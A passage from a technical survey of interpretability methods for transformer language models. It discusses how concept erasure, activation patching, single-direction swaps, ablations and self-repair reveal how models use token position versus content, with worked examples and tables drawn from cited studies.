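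A nonlinear reader can also still recover the place with certainty, because all four values in the last column are different. For tools alone, even a linear rule is enough, since 0.4 means first and 1.6 means last. Before the edit, the type coordinate didn't distinguish a first tool from a last one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts the global guarantee with a stricter one that must hold within each group.

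Counterbalancing the texts used to fit the eraser, so that type does not predict place in them, would protect the type coordinate. On ordinary texts, though, that coordinate would still help a linear probe predict place. If meaning and position are correlated, no edit can preserve all of the meaning and also make position unpredictable.

A later method, SPLINCE, keeps the linear guarantee while preserving the covariance between the hidden states and a label the experimenter cares about. Stronger erasers have their own drawbacks. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that a property is harder to recover when its method keeps fewer dimensions, but keeping fewer dimensions also leaves less room for other information. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that all of its quadratic erasers sometimes backfired, and recommends using them with caution.

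The result also depends on how the experimenter defines position. If z is the index as a single number, LEACE removes at most one direction. A signal that is high at both ends of a text and low in the middle can have zero covariance with that index and therefore survive. If z treats 20 ranks as separate categories, LEACE may remove up to 19 directions, with a greater risk of removing content as well.

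It is also unclear what a hidden state without position would be. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, uses LEACE to erase only properties that can be absent, such as a symptom. It calls erasure ill-defined for properties like occupation, where every alternative is a real value. Position is similar, since every token has an index. Erasing it may leave a token with an average of all positions, which never occurs in training.

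Finally, erasing position in one layer may not last. In a decoder, the next attention layer can write position back into the hidden states, and RoPE still affects the attention logits directly. So if the model's answers don't change after erasure, it may still have used position.

### Small effects, large effects and random directions

Ruscio and colleagues deleted the direction that best predicted absolute index at one layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Measured as described earlier, the influence of absolute index on attention fell by only 3%, so the rest of the model hardly depended on that direction for this effect.

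Two findings make that result less surprising. Ruscio and colleagues attribute 82% of the effect in this model to the causal mask, which leaves about 18% for the hidden states. The deletion removed roughly a sixth of what it could have. And if position occupies about nine dimensions, as Song and Zhong estimated for Llama 2, deleting one leaves about eight.

A large effect should be compared with the effect of deleting random directions. Wang deleted the two leading directions of the position part from the input of every layer, which also kept later layers from restoring them. The table shows how much this increased the model's loss on ordinary text. An increase of 4.2 means the correct next token gets, on average, about 1/67 of its former probability.

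| Model | Two leading position directions | Two random directions | Two directions with the most variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 4.2 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9.3 | 0.0 | 8.2 |

Deleting the position directions damages the Pythia models much more than deleting random directions, but the large losses may come from deleting strong signals of any kind. Two random directions out of thousands contain almost none of the variation in the hidden states, so they are a weak control. The last column gives a stronger one, deleting the two directions along which hidden states vary most on ordinary text, chosen without regard to position. This damages Pythia about as much as deleting the position directions.

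The first token may also be part of the explanation. Wang's sequences all begin with a special start marker, which his average includes. In the Llama and Mistral models that Ruscio and colleagues examined, the hidden state at the start marker is about 14 times as long as those at later tokens. If Pythia is similar, the leading position direction may mainly separate the start marker from all other tokens. Deleting it could then disrupt the many heads that direct most of their attention to the start marker, even if the model never used the difference between index 3 and index 6. Song and Zhong excluded the first token from their measurements because it distorts them.

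Random deletions are still worth running, because almost any interference damages some models. In GPT-Neo, deleting two random directions destroyed 60% to 98% of the model's ability to copy a repeated sequence, so Wang excluded the model from the comparison. Someone who deleted only position directions could have mistaken this fragility for evidence that copying in GPT-Neo depends on position.

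## What do swaps of internal states reveal?

Deleting positional information can leave a model with hidden states that no text would produce. An interchange intervention, or activation patching, instead replaces a state with one that the model produced for another text. The experimenter runs the model on a source text and stores a state, such as the output of one attention head or the running vector at the last token. The experimenter then runs the model on the original text with the stored state in place of its own, so every later layer computes from the replacement. If the answer changes, the new answer is a clue to what the stored state contained.

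How much a swap reveals depends on the two texts, which should be chosen so that each explanation under consideration predicts a different answer.

### Two names, two signals

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that isn't repeated. They found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that write a signal into the running vector at the last token. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to select which name to copy. Part of it, the position signal, steers these heads away from a name based on its order among the names (here, the second). A weaker part, the token signal, steers them away from the repeated name itself, John, regardless of its position.

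The table shows three possible source texts for a swap of this signal into the original sentence.

| Source text | Signal steers away from | Answer if rank decides | Answer if token identity decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave... | first name, "John" | John | Mary |
| Then, John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave... | second name, "Mary" | Mary | John |
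| Then, Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave... | first name, "Mary" | John | John |

The third source changes both signals, so it is probably the most likely to change the answer, but it can't show which signal was responsible.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) ran swaps of the first kind. When they exchanged the whole running vector at the last token after layer 8, GPT-2 gave the wrong name 54.8% of the time. The token signal can't explain those changes, because the repeated name was the same in both texts. The remaining cases are harder to interpret because, with only two names available, the answer would be Mary whether the token signal determined the answer or the swap had no effect.

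*Visual symbolic mechanisms* solved this problem with two swaps. Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, was given a picture of two objects and a caption that described only object A, so it had to describe object B. The first swap used internal states from a picture in which the objects had traded places. Swapping a head that represents the target's place should make the model name A's colour, while swapping a head that represents the target's colour should change nothing. The second swap used states from a picture in which a new object C stood where B had been. Here, swapping a colour head should make the model name C's colour, and swapping a place head should change nothing. Swapping a head that plays no part should not change the answer in either case. The place heads were mainly in layers 18 to 21 and the colour heads in layers 21 to 27, which suggests that the model first determines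 where the target is and then retrieves what it looks like.

### A different answer for each explanation

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used longer lists, so that a single swap could separate several explanations.

| | Original | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second clause | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third clause | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth clause | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
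| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | tea | pie |

They put the source's running vector at the last token into the original run. They did this at a layer where the model had gathered the information it needed to find the answer but hadn't yet retrieved it. The patched model can then give four answers:

- "Jam" means that the vector held the rank of a clause. Ann is in the second clause of the source, and the second clause of the original is about jam. This is the positional mechanism.
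- "Ale" means that it held the name to look for. In the original, Ann loves ale. This is the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it held a pointer to the token "pie", which the model can follow to wherever "pie" now stands. This is the reflexive mechanism.
- "Tea" means that the swap changed nothing.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the vector of "tea" can include information about Tim, because Tim comes first. The model can therefore answer "What does Tim love?" by finding an item marked with Tim's name. It can't answer "Who loves tea?" this way, because the vector of "Tim" can't include information about the later word "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that "Tim" instead supplies a pointer to itself, which is copied to "tea". The word "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer and passes it to the last token, and the model follows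 it back to "Tim".

The swap alone doesn't show that the positional mechanism uses ordinal rank, since the second clause also has nearly the same token index and distance from the question in both lists. An experiment by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* provides better evidence. In a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they kept the vectors of two names unchanged but altered the indices that RoPE used for them until the names had traded places. The model's answers barely changed, so neither index nor distance was the main link between a name and its country. Researchers can also insert dummy clauses, as in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, so that items of different rank have the same token index.

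The answer "pie" is also ambiguous. It was the correct answer in the source, so the swapped vector might have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed Ann's food in the source to cod, which doesn't appear in the original. If the vector contained the answer, the patched model should output "cod". If it contained a pointer, the pointer would have no target. The model didn't output "cod". It did when they made the swap one layer later, after retrieval, so the model is generally able to name something that isn't in the text.

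### Reliable at the ends, blurred in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, mainly on lists of 20 groups. A group is a set of linked items, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument. They wrote ten tasks but used all ten on only two of the models, and used two tasks on the other seven.

In Gemma 2 2B, the swapped rank determined almost every answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle of the list. The other answers either followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism or came from groups close to the one that rank pointed to. The answers from nearby groups suggest that rank influenced them too, but too imprecisely to select the exact group it pointed to. The other models showed the same pattern, and in the Qwen family rank was more effective in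 larger models.

Rank information became less reliable for the middle groups as the list grew from 3 to 20 groups. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until all had the same length. The pattern still depended mainly on the number of groups. But when they added about 10,000 tokens of filler to a list of 20 groups, Gemma 2 2B had almost no usable rank information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

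A linear probe also distinguished the first and last groups well but confused those in the middle, so the model may represent middle ranks poorly. This can't be the whole explanation for every model, because a probe decoded rank well in Enouen and Galhotra's models even though few answers followed rank.

The 20% figure describes a conflict that ordinary text doesn't create. In the unmodified original, the fourth clause, Tim's name and the pointer to "tea" all lead to the same answer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made rank agree with one of the other two mechanisms, the model almost always gave the answer they shared. The swap therefore measures how often rank prevails over the others, not how often the model needs it. When neither the name nor the pointer had anything to match in the original text, the model fell back on rank, and many of its answers came from neighbouring groups.

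### Combining the three mechanisms

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; i_P, σ) + w_L · [i = i_L] + w_R · [i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour exactly one group. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also favours neighbouring groups. Its width σ varies with i_P and is greatest in the middle of the list. The weights w_L and w_R also depend on the group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

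They fitted this formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers to questions about musicians, their music and their instruments, then tested it on combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R that they hadn't used for fitting. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means identical.

| Version of the formula | Answer is first in its group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
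| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Rank alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Rank alone, as one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Removing the reflexive mechanism does the most damage when the answer comes first in its group, and removing the lexical mechanism does the most damage when the answer comes last. This is expected given the causal mask.

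Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the result as 95% agreement, but this is a similarity score, not the share of answers the formula predicts. Treating all groups as equally likely already gives a similarity of about 0.5. The formula also predicts probabilities averaged over 150 swaps for each combination, so it describes typical behaviour and doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

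Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "the prevailing view" for the version in which rank picks out one exact group. It does worse than treating all groups alike, because the measure penalises confident mistakes. Letting rank be imprecise raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76, even without the other mechanisms, so the prevailing view falls short partly because it treats rank as exact.

The mechanisms also interact. The lexical effect was stronger when the group it favoured was close to the one favoured by rank, and weaker when that group was close to the one favoured by the reflexive mechanism. The formula fits well without terms for these interactions, so they seem to matter little on average, though they could change the answer when two groups are nearly tied.

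### Why short lists pointed to rank

In Feng and Steinhardt's main task, a text says, for example, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. They averaged the difference between the vectors of the second and first countries over 500 texts. Averaging largely cancels out the particular countries and leaves what distinguishes the second position from the first. They added this average to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model answered with the other person's city. Doing the same to the names had a similar effect, and doing it to both names and countries restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

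Feng and Steinhardt concluded that the model attaches a tag, or binding ID, to each name and country and links those with matching tags. The tags carried over between tasks, for example from coloured shapes to countries. However, their averaging method could only find tags that vary with rank, because a tag derived from Alice's name would have cancelled out along with the names.

The answer changed even though the edit left any trace of Alice's name in the vector for France untouched, so rank outweighed token identity in these texts. But the list had only two items, so both were at an end, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found rank most reliable. The main task also asked only for the later item in a clause, which doesn't require a reflexive pointer. In an appendix, Feng and Steinhardt asked for the earlier item and found the same pattern, but again with only two clauses.

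Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model had to classify film reviews using options listed in advance, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". In the source text, the letters were swapped. From it, Feng and Steinhardt copied only the states of the last piece of each option word and the space after it, which were the same in both texts. If the model linked letters and options through rank, this should have made no difference, since each option had kept its rank. But the model almost always switched to the source's letters, so the states must have included the letter itself.

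*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* examined lists of seven objects in boxes. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of the box labels lay further along a single direction as rank increased. When the experimenters edited the state of the first box in the question along this direction, the answer moved down the list. For Box Z, which held the coffee, one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two changed it to "map". A third step sometimes produced "map" again, and some edits skipped an object, as one would expect if the boundaries between ranks are blurred. These edits show that changing rank is enough to change the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on rank, because the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had no competing answers.

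Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, also found a positional mechanism, in experiments with two or three groups. They call the general pattern a lookback. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it, the model first gathers information about a group in the vector of the group's last item, where the information serves as an address. A later token holds a matching pointer, which attention uses to find the address and retrieve the contents. The pointer could consist of a rank, a name or a reference to a token, so finding a lookback doesn't show which of these the model uses. With only two or three groups, a single swap also can't distinguish all three mechanisms from one another and from "no change", because these four outcomes would each need a different answer from the list.

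### Token identity is still not meaning

The lexical mechanism finds Ann's clause by matching one "Ann" with another, so the swaps by Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate rank from token identity. They don't test whether a model selected a noun for its meaning.

Testing for meaning requires a source whose answer belongs to the right category but doesn't appear in the original. For example:

- original: "Tim saw a cloud, a key and a coat. The thing he wore was the" (normal answer "coat");
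- source: "Tim saw a wrench, a hat and a cloud. The thing he used was the" (normal answer "wrench").

Suppose an experimenter moves the vector at the final "the" from the source to the original. The model should answer "cloud" if the vector contains the rank "first", or "key" if it contains the requirement that the object be a tool. "Coat" would mean that the swap didn't change the answer, and "wrench" would mean that the model had already retrieved the source's answer. The model can't answer "key" by matching the token "wrench", because "wrench" isn't in the original. The experimenter would still have to vary the nouns and their order, in case the model prefers the word "key".

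### Swapping a single direction

A swap of the whole vector transfers rank, name and pointer together, and only the choice of texts keeps them apart. Some researchers try to transfer just one of them by swapping a single direction. If h is a state in the original run, h* the corresponding state in the source run and v a direction of length 1, the new state is

h + (v · h* − v · h) v.

A swap can replace the part of a model's internal state that lies along a direction v with the same part from another input, leaving everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Distributed alignment search trains v so that the swap produces the answer a hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues warn that such a swap can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use v.

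Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The network ignores the first coordinate and the second is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output. Suppose x is 1 in the original and 5 in the source, and the experimenter swaps the direction halfway between the first two coordinates. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The swap used the difference in the ignored coordinate to activate the second, which is normally 0, so it only appears to have found where the network stores x.

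Makelov and colleagues found something similar when they searched GPT-2 for the position signal in the sentences about Mary and John. They looked in the feed-forward part of layer 8, which researchers had previously found contributes little to this task, and in the running vector after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

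| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

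When they removed the component of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the effect mostly disappeared in the feed-forward part but largely remained in the running vector. They call the feed-forward effect an illusion and recommend searching in the running vector, through which all information at a token has to pass. Even there, the trained direction produced more wrong answers than swapping the whole vector. Its success rate therefore measures how well an optimised edit can change the answer, and the position signal alone may have a smaller effect.

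Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects sound explanations. In the small network, the third coordinate carries the signal. But if one removes the part of this direction that can't affect the output, the swap changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count the correct direction as an illusion too.

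They also regard a result of 4.2% wrong answers as a failure to find anything. A change in log-odds can look impressive without affecting the answer. For example, the preference for the correct name is halved when its probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects matter because several components often contribute to the same signal, and three of them with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

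The two groups agree on most of the evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got the predicted answer in 4% of swaps in the feed-forward part and 70% in the running vector. They also found that the position signal was spread over many attention heads in layer 8. No single head was enough for a successful swap, although leaving out either of the two heads Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified there reduced success the most.

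Their objection weakens the test that removes part of a direction, but Makelov and colleagues have other evidence. Swapping the whole feed-forward state slightly increased the preference for the correct name, so the layer as a whole wasn't supplying the position signal. It might contain two signals that normally cancel out. However, Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A random layer can't have learned to represent the order of names, so a successful swap alone doesn't show that a layer has learned to do so.

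This problem doesn't affect the main results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, because they swapped whole running vectors. It is more relevant to *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026). They studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Jose was born and where he lives now. In the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a plane in which one direction follows the person's rank and the other follows the relation's rank. Shifting a state along the second direction made the model favour the answer for the next relation.

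As a control, Dai and colleagues disturbed the states along random directions, which had little or no effect. This shows that the plane matters more than an arbitrary one, but a misleading direction of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe would also pass this test. A more informative test would compare the edit with swapping in the whole state from a text with the desired ranks.

Swaps of single directions also have a more basic problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the usual measure of their success assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the hidden state. The coordinate described earlier, which is +1 for a key in first place or a box in last place and −1 otherwise, violates this assumption. Suppose an experimenter copies its value from a key in first place into the vector of a box also in first place. Both nouns have the same rank, so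 a swap of rank should change nothing. But the box's coordinate changes from −1 to +1, and later layers treat the box as the last noun.

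## How should an effect be divided when the two act together?

A swap can show that positional information changes an answer, but not how much of a model's accuracy depends on position and how much on content. Suppose an experimenter could completely remove either kind of information from a model that has to choose between the key and the box. These accuracies are invented:

| Information the model has | Accuracy |
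|---|---|
| Position and content | 90% |
| Content only | 60% |
| Position only | 55% |
| Neither | 50% |

Removing position costs 30 points if the model still has content, but only 5 if the experimenter has already removed content. Removing content likewise costs 35 points or 10. The two losses from the intact model add up to 65 points, although the model loses only 40 when both are gone. The difference is the interaction:

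90 − 60 − 55 + 50 = 25.

These 25 points appear only when the model has both kinds of information. Position alone adds 5 points to the 50% that guessing would give, and content alone adds 10.

### Shares of a joint effect

Shapley shares, an idea from game theory, divide the 40 points by averaging each part's cost over every order of removal. Position gets (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5 points and content gets (35 + 10)/2 = 22.5. The shares add up to the total because position and content each receive half of the interaction. That equal split is a convention, and nothing in the model corresponds to it. Three very different models, also invented, can have the same shares:

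| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Without position | 60% | 72.5% | 85% |
| Without content | 55% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Without both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Interaction | 25 | 0 | −25 |
| Share of position | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Share of content | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Model A needs position and content together, model B adds up their separate contributions, and model C performs almost as well with either one alone as with both. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that a standard framework for judging explanations assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. An experimenter who made this assumption about model C and removed one kind of information at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

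The order of removal matters for real attention heads too. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examines the heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete the sentences about Mary and John. The researchers put each head's state from a text with unrelated names into the normal run, and its normal state into the run on the other text. For one name-copying head, the first swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.29 logits, while the second increased it by 2.58. The difference, −2.28, is the interaction between this head and the rest of the model. A Shapley share would credit the head with 1.43, which matches neither measurement.

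An interaction can also combine different kinds of effect. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) separates what a cause contributes alone, what it duplicates from other causes and what it adds only in combination with them, but notes that the definition of redundancy is ambiguous. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which each of three features adds 1/2 if the other two are present and nothing otherwise. The interaction score for a pair is 0 or ±1/4, depending on the index used. An analysis of distance, rank and meaning that scored only pairs could similarly misrepresent an effect that depends on all three.

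### The choice of scale

Whether two factors interact can depend on how the experimenter measures the result. Suppose position adds 2 and content adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, which here equal the difference between the two answers' logits. If the model always gives the more probable answer and guesses when they are tied, the results are:

| Scale | Intact | Without position | Without content | Without both | Interaction |
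|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 99.3% | 95.3% | 88.1% | 50% | −34 points |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | −50 points |

Position and content are independent in log-odds, but in accuracy they look like perfect substitutes. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, give a similar example from a study of lung cancer, in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and both together by 43.1. If the effects multiplied, the joint figure would be 221.3, and if they added, it would be 30.9. The data therefore show a strong interaction on the multiplicative scale and little or none on the additive scale.

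Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the scale makes the effects additive. The 25-point interaction in the first example is removable in principle. Converting to log-odds still leaves an interaction of 1.59, but it would vanish on a scale where the step from 50% to 55% was the same size as the step from 60% to 90%. Few people would find such a scale meaningful, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against using one just to remove an interaction.

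No change of scale can remove an interaction in which an effect reverses direction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such an interaction between the 26 heads of the known circuit for the Mary and John task and the model's other 118 heads. Ablating the other heads lowered the preference for the correct name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowered the preference less (by 3.68) than ablating the circuit alone (by 4.75).

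Floors and ceilings can also hide effects. In the first example, the model without content scores 55%, so removing position can lower its score by only 5 points before it reaches chance, even if position is as useful to it as before. A ceiling can make two factors look independent when they interact. If the log-odds are 12 in the intact model, 7 with either factor removed and 6 with both removed, the interaction is 4 in log-odds but less than a tenth of a percentage point in probability.

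A ceiling on accuracy can also create an interaction. Psychologists discovered this when studying the attentional blink, a brief lapse in noticing a second target soon after a first. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reviews experiments with conflicting results on whether a harder first target makes the lapse worse. The accuracy curves converged near 100% in every experiment that found such a relationship and were roughly parallel in the others.

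Similar texts can also make an interaction look small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by each of their two swaps. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the texts differed only in where each name appeared, but 0.51 when the second text had unrelated names. They prove that the interaction shrinks as the internal states of the two runs become more alike. An interaction that is small when measured with "a key and a box" and "a box and a key" may therefore be larger with less similar texts.

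### What an ablation leaves in place

In the cases so far, the experimenter could remove position or content completely. A real ablation replaces a component's output with another value, and the choice of value determines what the ablation tests.

| Replacement for a head's output | What remains |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Nothing from the head, but the running vector may have an unusual length |
| Its average over all tokens | Whatever its outputs have in common |
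| Its average over many texts at the same index | The average effect of position |
| Its output on another text (resampling) | Whatever the two texts share, often including the index |
| Its output with equal attention to all visible tokens | The content of those tokens and traces of the index from the causal mask |

Averaging at the same index can mislead studies of position because it removes differences in content but keeps the positional signal. A head that carries only position would therefore seem useless under this ablation. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses equal attention to remove all content-dependent attention. This also removes any preference for particular distances, but some positional information still gets through because the first token's share of the average shrinks at later positions.

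Zeros can even insert a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare a neuron's activation a on one text with its activation a′ on a matched text that calls for the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint between them, replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the activation alone, 0 removes the difference between the texts, and −1 is a full swap. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 when the key comes first and 3 when it comes last. In the first text, setting the activation to 0 gives a dose of −4, which inserts a signal for "key last" four times as strong as the natural one instead of just removing the signal for "key first". The average activation over a balanced set of texts is usually near the midpoint, but replacing the activation with that average can still give a large dose for a pair whose two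 activations are close together.

### When other components compensate

An ablation underestimates a component's effect if the rest of the model compensates for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

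Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution.

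Part of this effect arises because a transformer divides the running vector by a number proportional to its length before computing the logits. Ablating a head tends to shorten the vector, so the division makes everything else in it larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure imprecise. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the divisor fixed.

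Other heads can also take over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small. The preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two heads that normally push against the correct name and do so less once the name-copying heads are gone.

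Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair is often an opposition that was already there. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. When they varied the dose λ in these neurons, the contribution of a later unit roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

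If γ is negative, the unit opposes the neurons in the intact model, and ablating the neurons removes that opposition. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted results at doses the researchers hadn't used to fit them.

This evidence comes mainly from one task, but it changes how the backup heads should be interpreted. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, ablating one backup head reduced performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name-copying heads were removed. The head may have been dormant and then switched on, or it may have had own = 0.31 and γ = −0.26, which would produce the same two numbers without a switch. Intermediate doses could distinguish these explanations, since a switch would give a flat line followed by a rise.

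If a model still answers correctly after an experimenter ablates its positional heads, position may not have mattered, or other heads may have compensated. Gong and colleagues tested for compensation by removing the name-copying heads again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. The preference for the correct name fell by a further 0.57.

### A test of subject-verb heads

Even a clear drop after an intervention needs a comparison, because interfering with almost any heads can change a model's output. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four heads in GPT-2 Small that attend from a verb to its subject. Earlier researchers had selected these heads for finding subjects more often than a rule that always picks the word before the verb, so the heads don't merely track nearness.

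Timkey and Linzen used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", in which the wrong noun is closer to the verb. The continuation "blooming" fits only the flower, and "made" fits only the bed. They forced the four heads to attend from the verb only to the bed. They scored the model's preference between the two continuations on a scale where 1 means it behaves as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 as if the bed were. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject.

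They then made the same intervention on 500 random sets of four heads. On the word pairs, the random heads had a larger effect than the subject-verb heads in 12.3% of simulations, above the researchers' 5% limit. On the full distribution of next words, the figure was 3.5%, which is weak evidence that the subject-verb heads are special.

The random heads came from the whole model, while the subject-verb heads are in layers 2 to 6 of 12. A change in an early layer passes through more layers afterward, so depth alone could make its effect larger or smaller. Random sets should therefore have the same number of heads in each layer as the subject-verb set, and outputs of similar size, since heads with larger outputs can do more damage. Gong and colleagues used an even stricter control, keeping only the 16 of 5,000 random sets that best matched the name-copying heads in depth, damage to the task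 and change in the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backup heads.

The study also shows why an experimenter must measure the model's output as well as its attention. The intervention completely redirected the heads' attention at the verb, but most of the model's preference didn't change. This doesn't prove that the model doesn't use these heads, because other components may also carry information about the subject.

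### A test of heads that respond to counts

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, ran more of these checks. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each B or C, and asked for one of two words, "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how much the difference between the words' logits changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and searched for small sets of heads responsible for this count effect. Ablating a good set should remove the effect, and replacing the set's outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count should reproduce it.

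They did this with all the Bs first, all the Cs first, the symbols alternating, and a random order. The selected sets had between 1 and 12 heads, and ablating them removed 66% to 92% of the count effect. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2% to 7%. Three audits then tested how far the result depended on the setup:

- **Ordering:** With the counts fixed, changing the order still shifted the output by 0.32 to 1.85 logits, while the count effects themselves ranged from 0.24 to 3.18. A set chosen for one order often failed to reproduce the effect in another.
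- **Readout:** A set chosen with "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog".
- **Replacement method:** Across eight ways of replacing the heads' outputs, the weakest removed between 52% and 81% of the effect, depending on the order.

The ordering audit matters most for separating position from content. Changing the number of Bs also changes the symbols' positions, so it would be wrong to call these heads pure counters.

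Li and colleagues also separated the effect of where the heads attended from the effect of what they wrote. In representative heads for three of the orders, replacing only what the heads wrote reproduced the count effect with a score of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, while replacing only where they attended scored 0.12 to 0.35.

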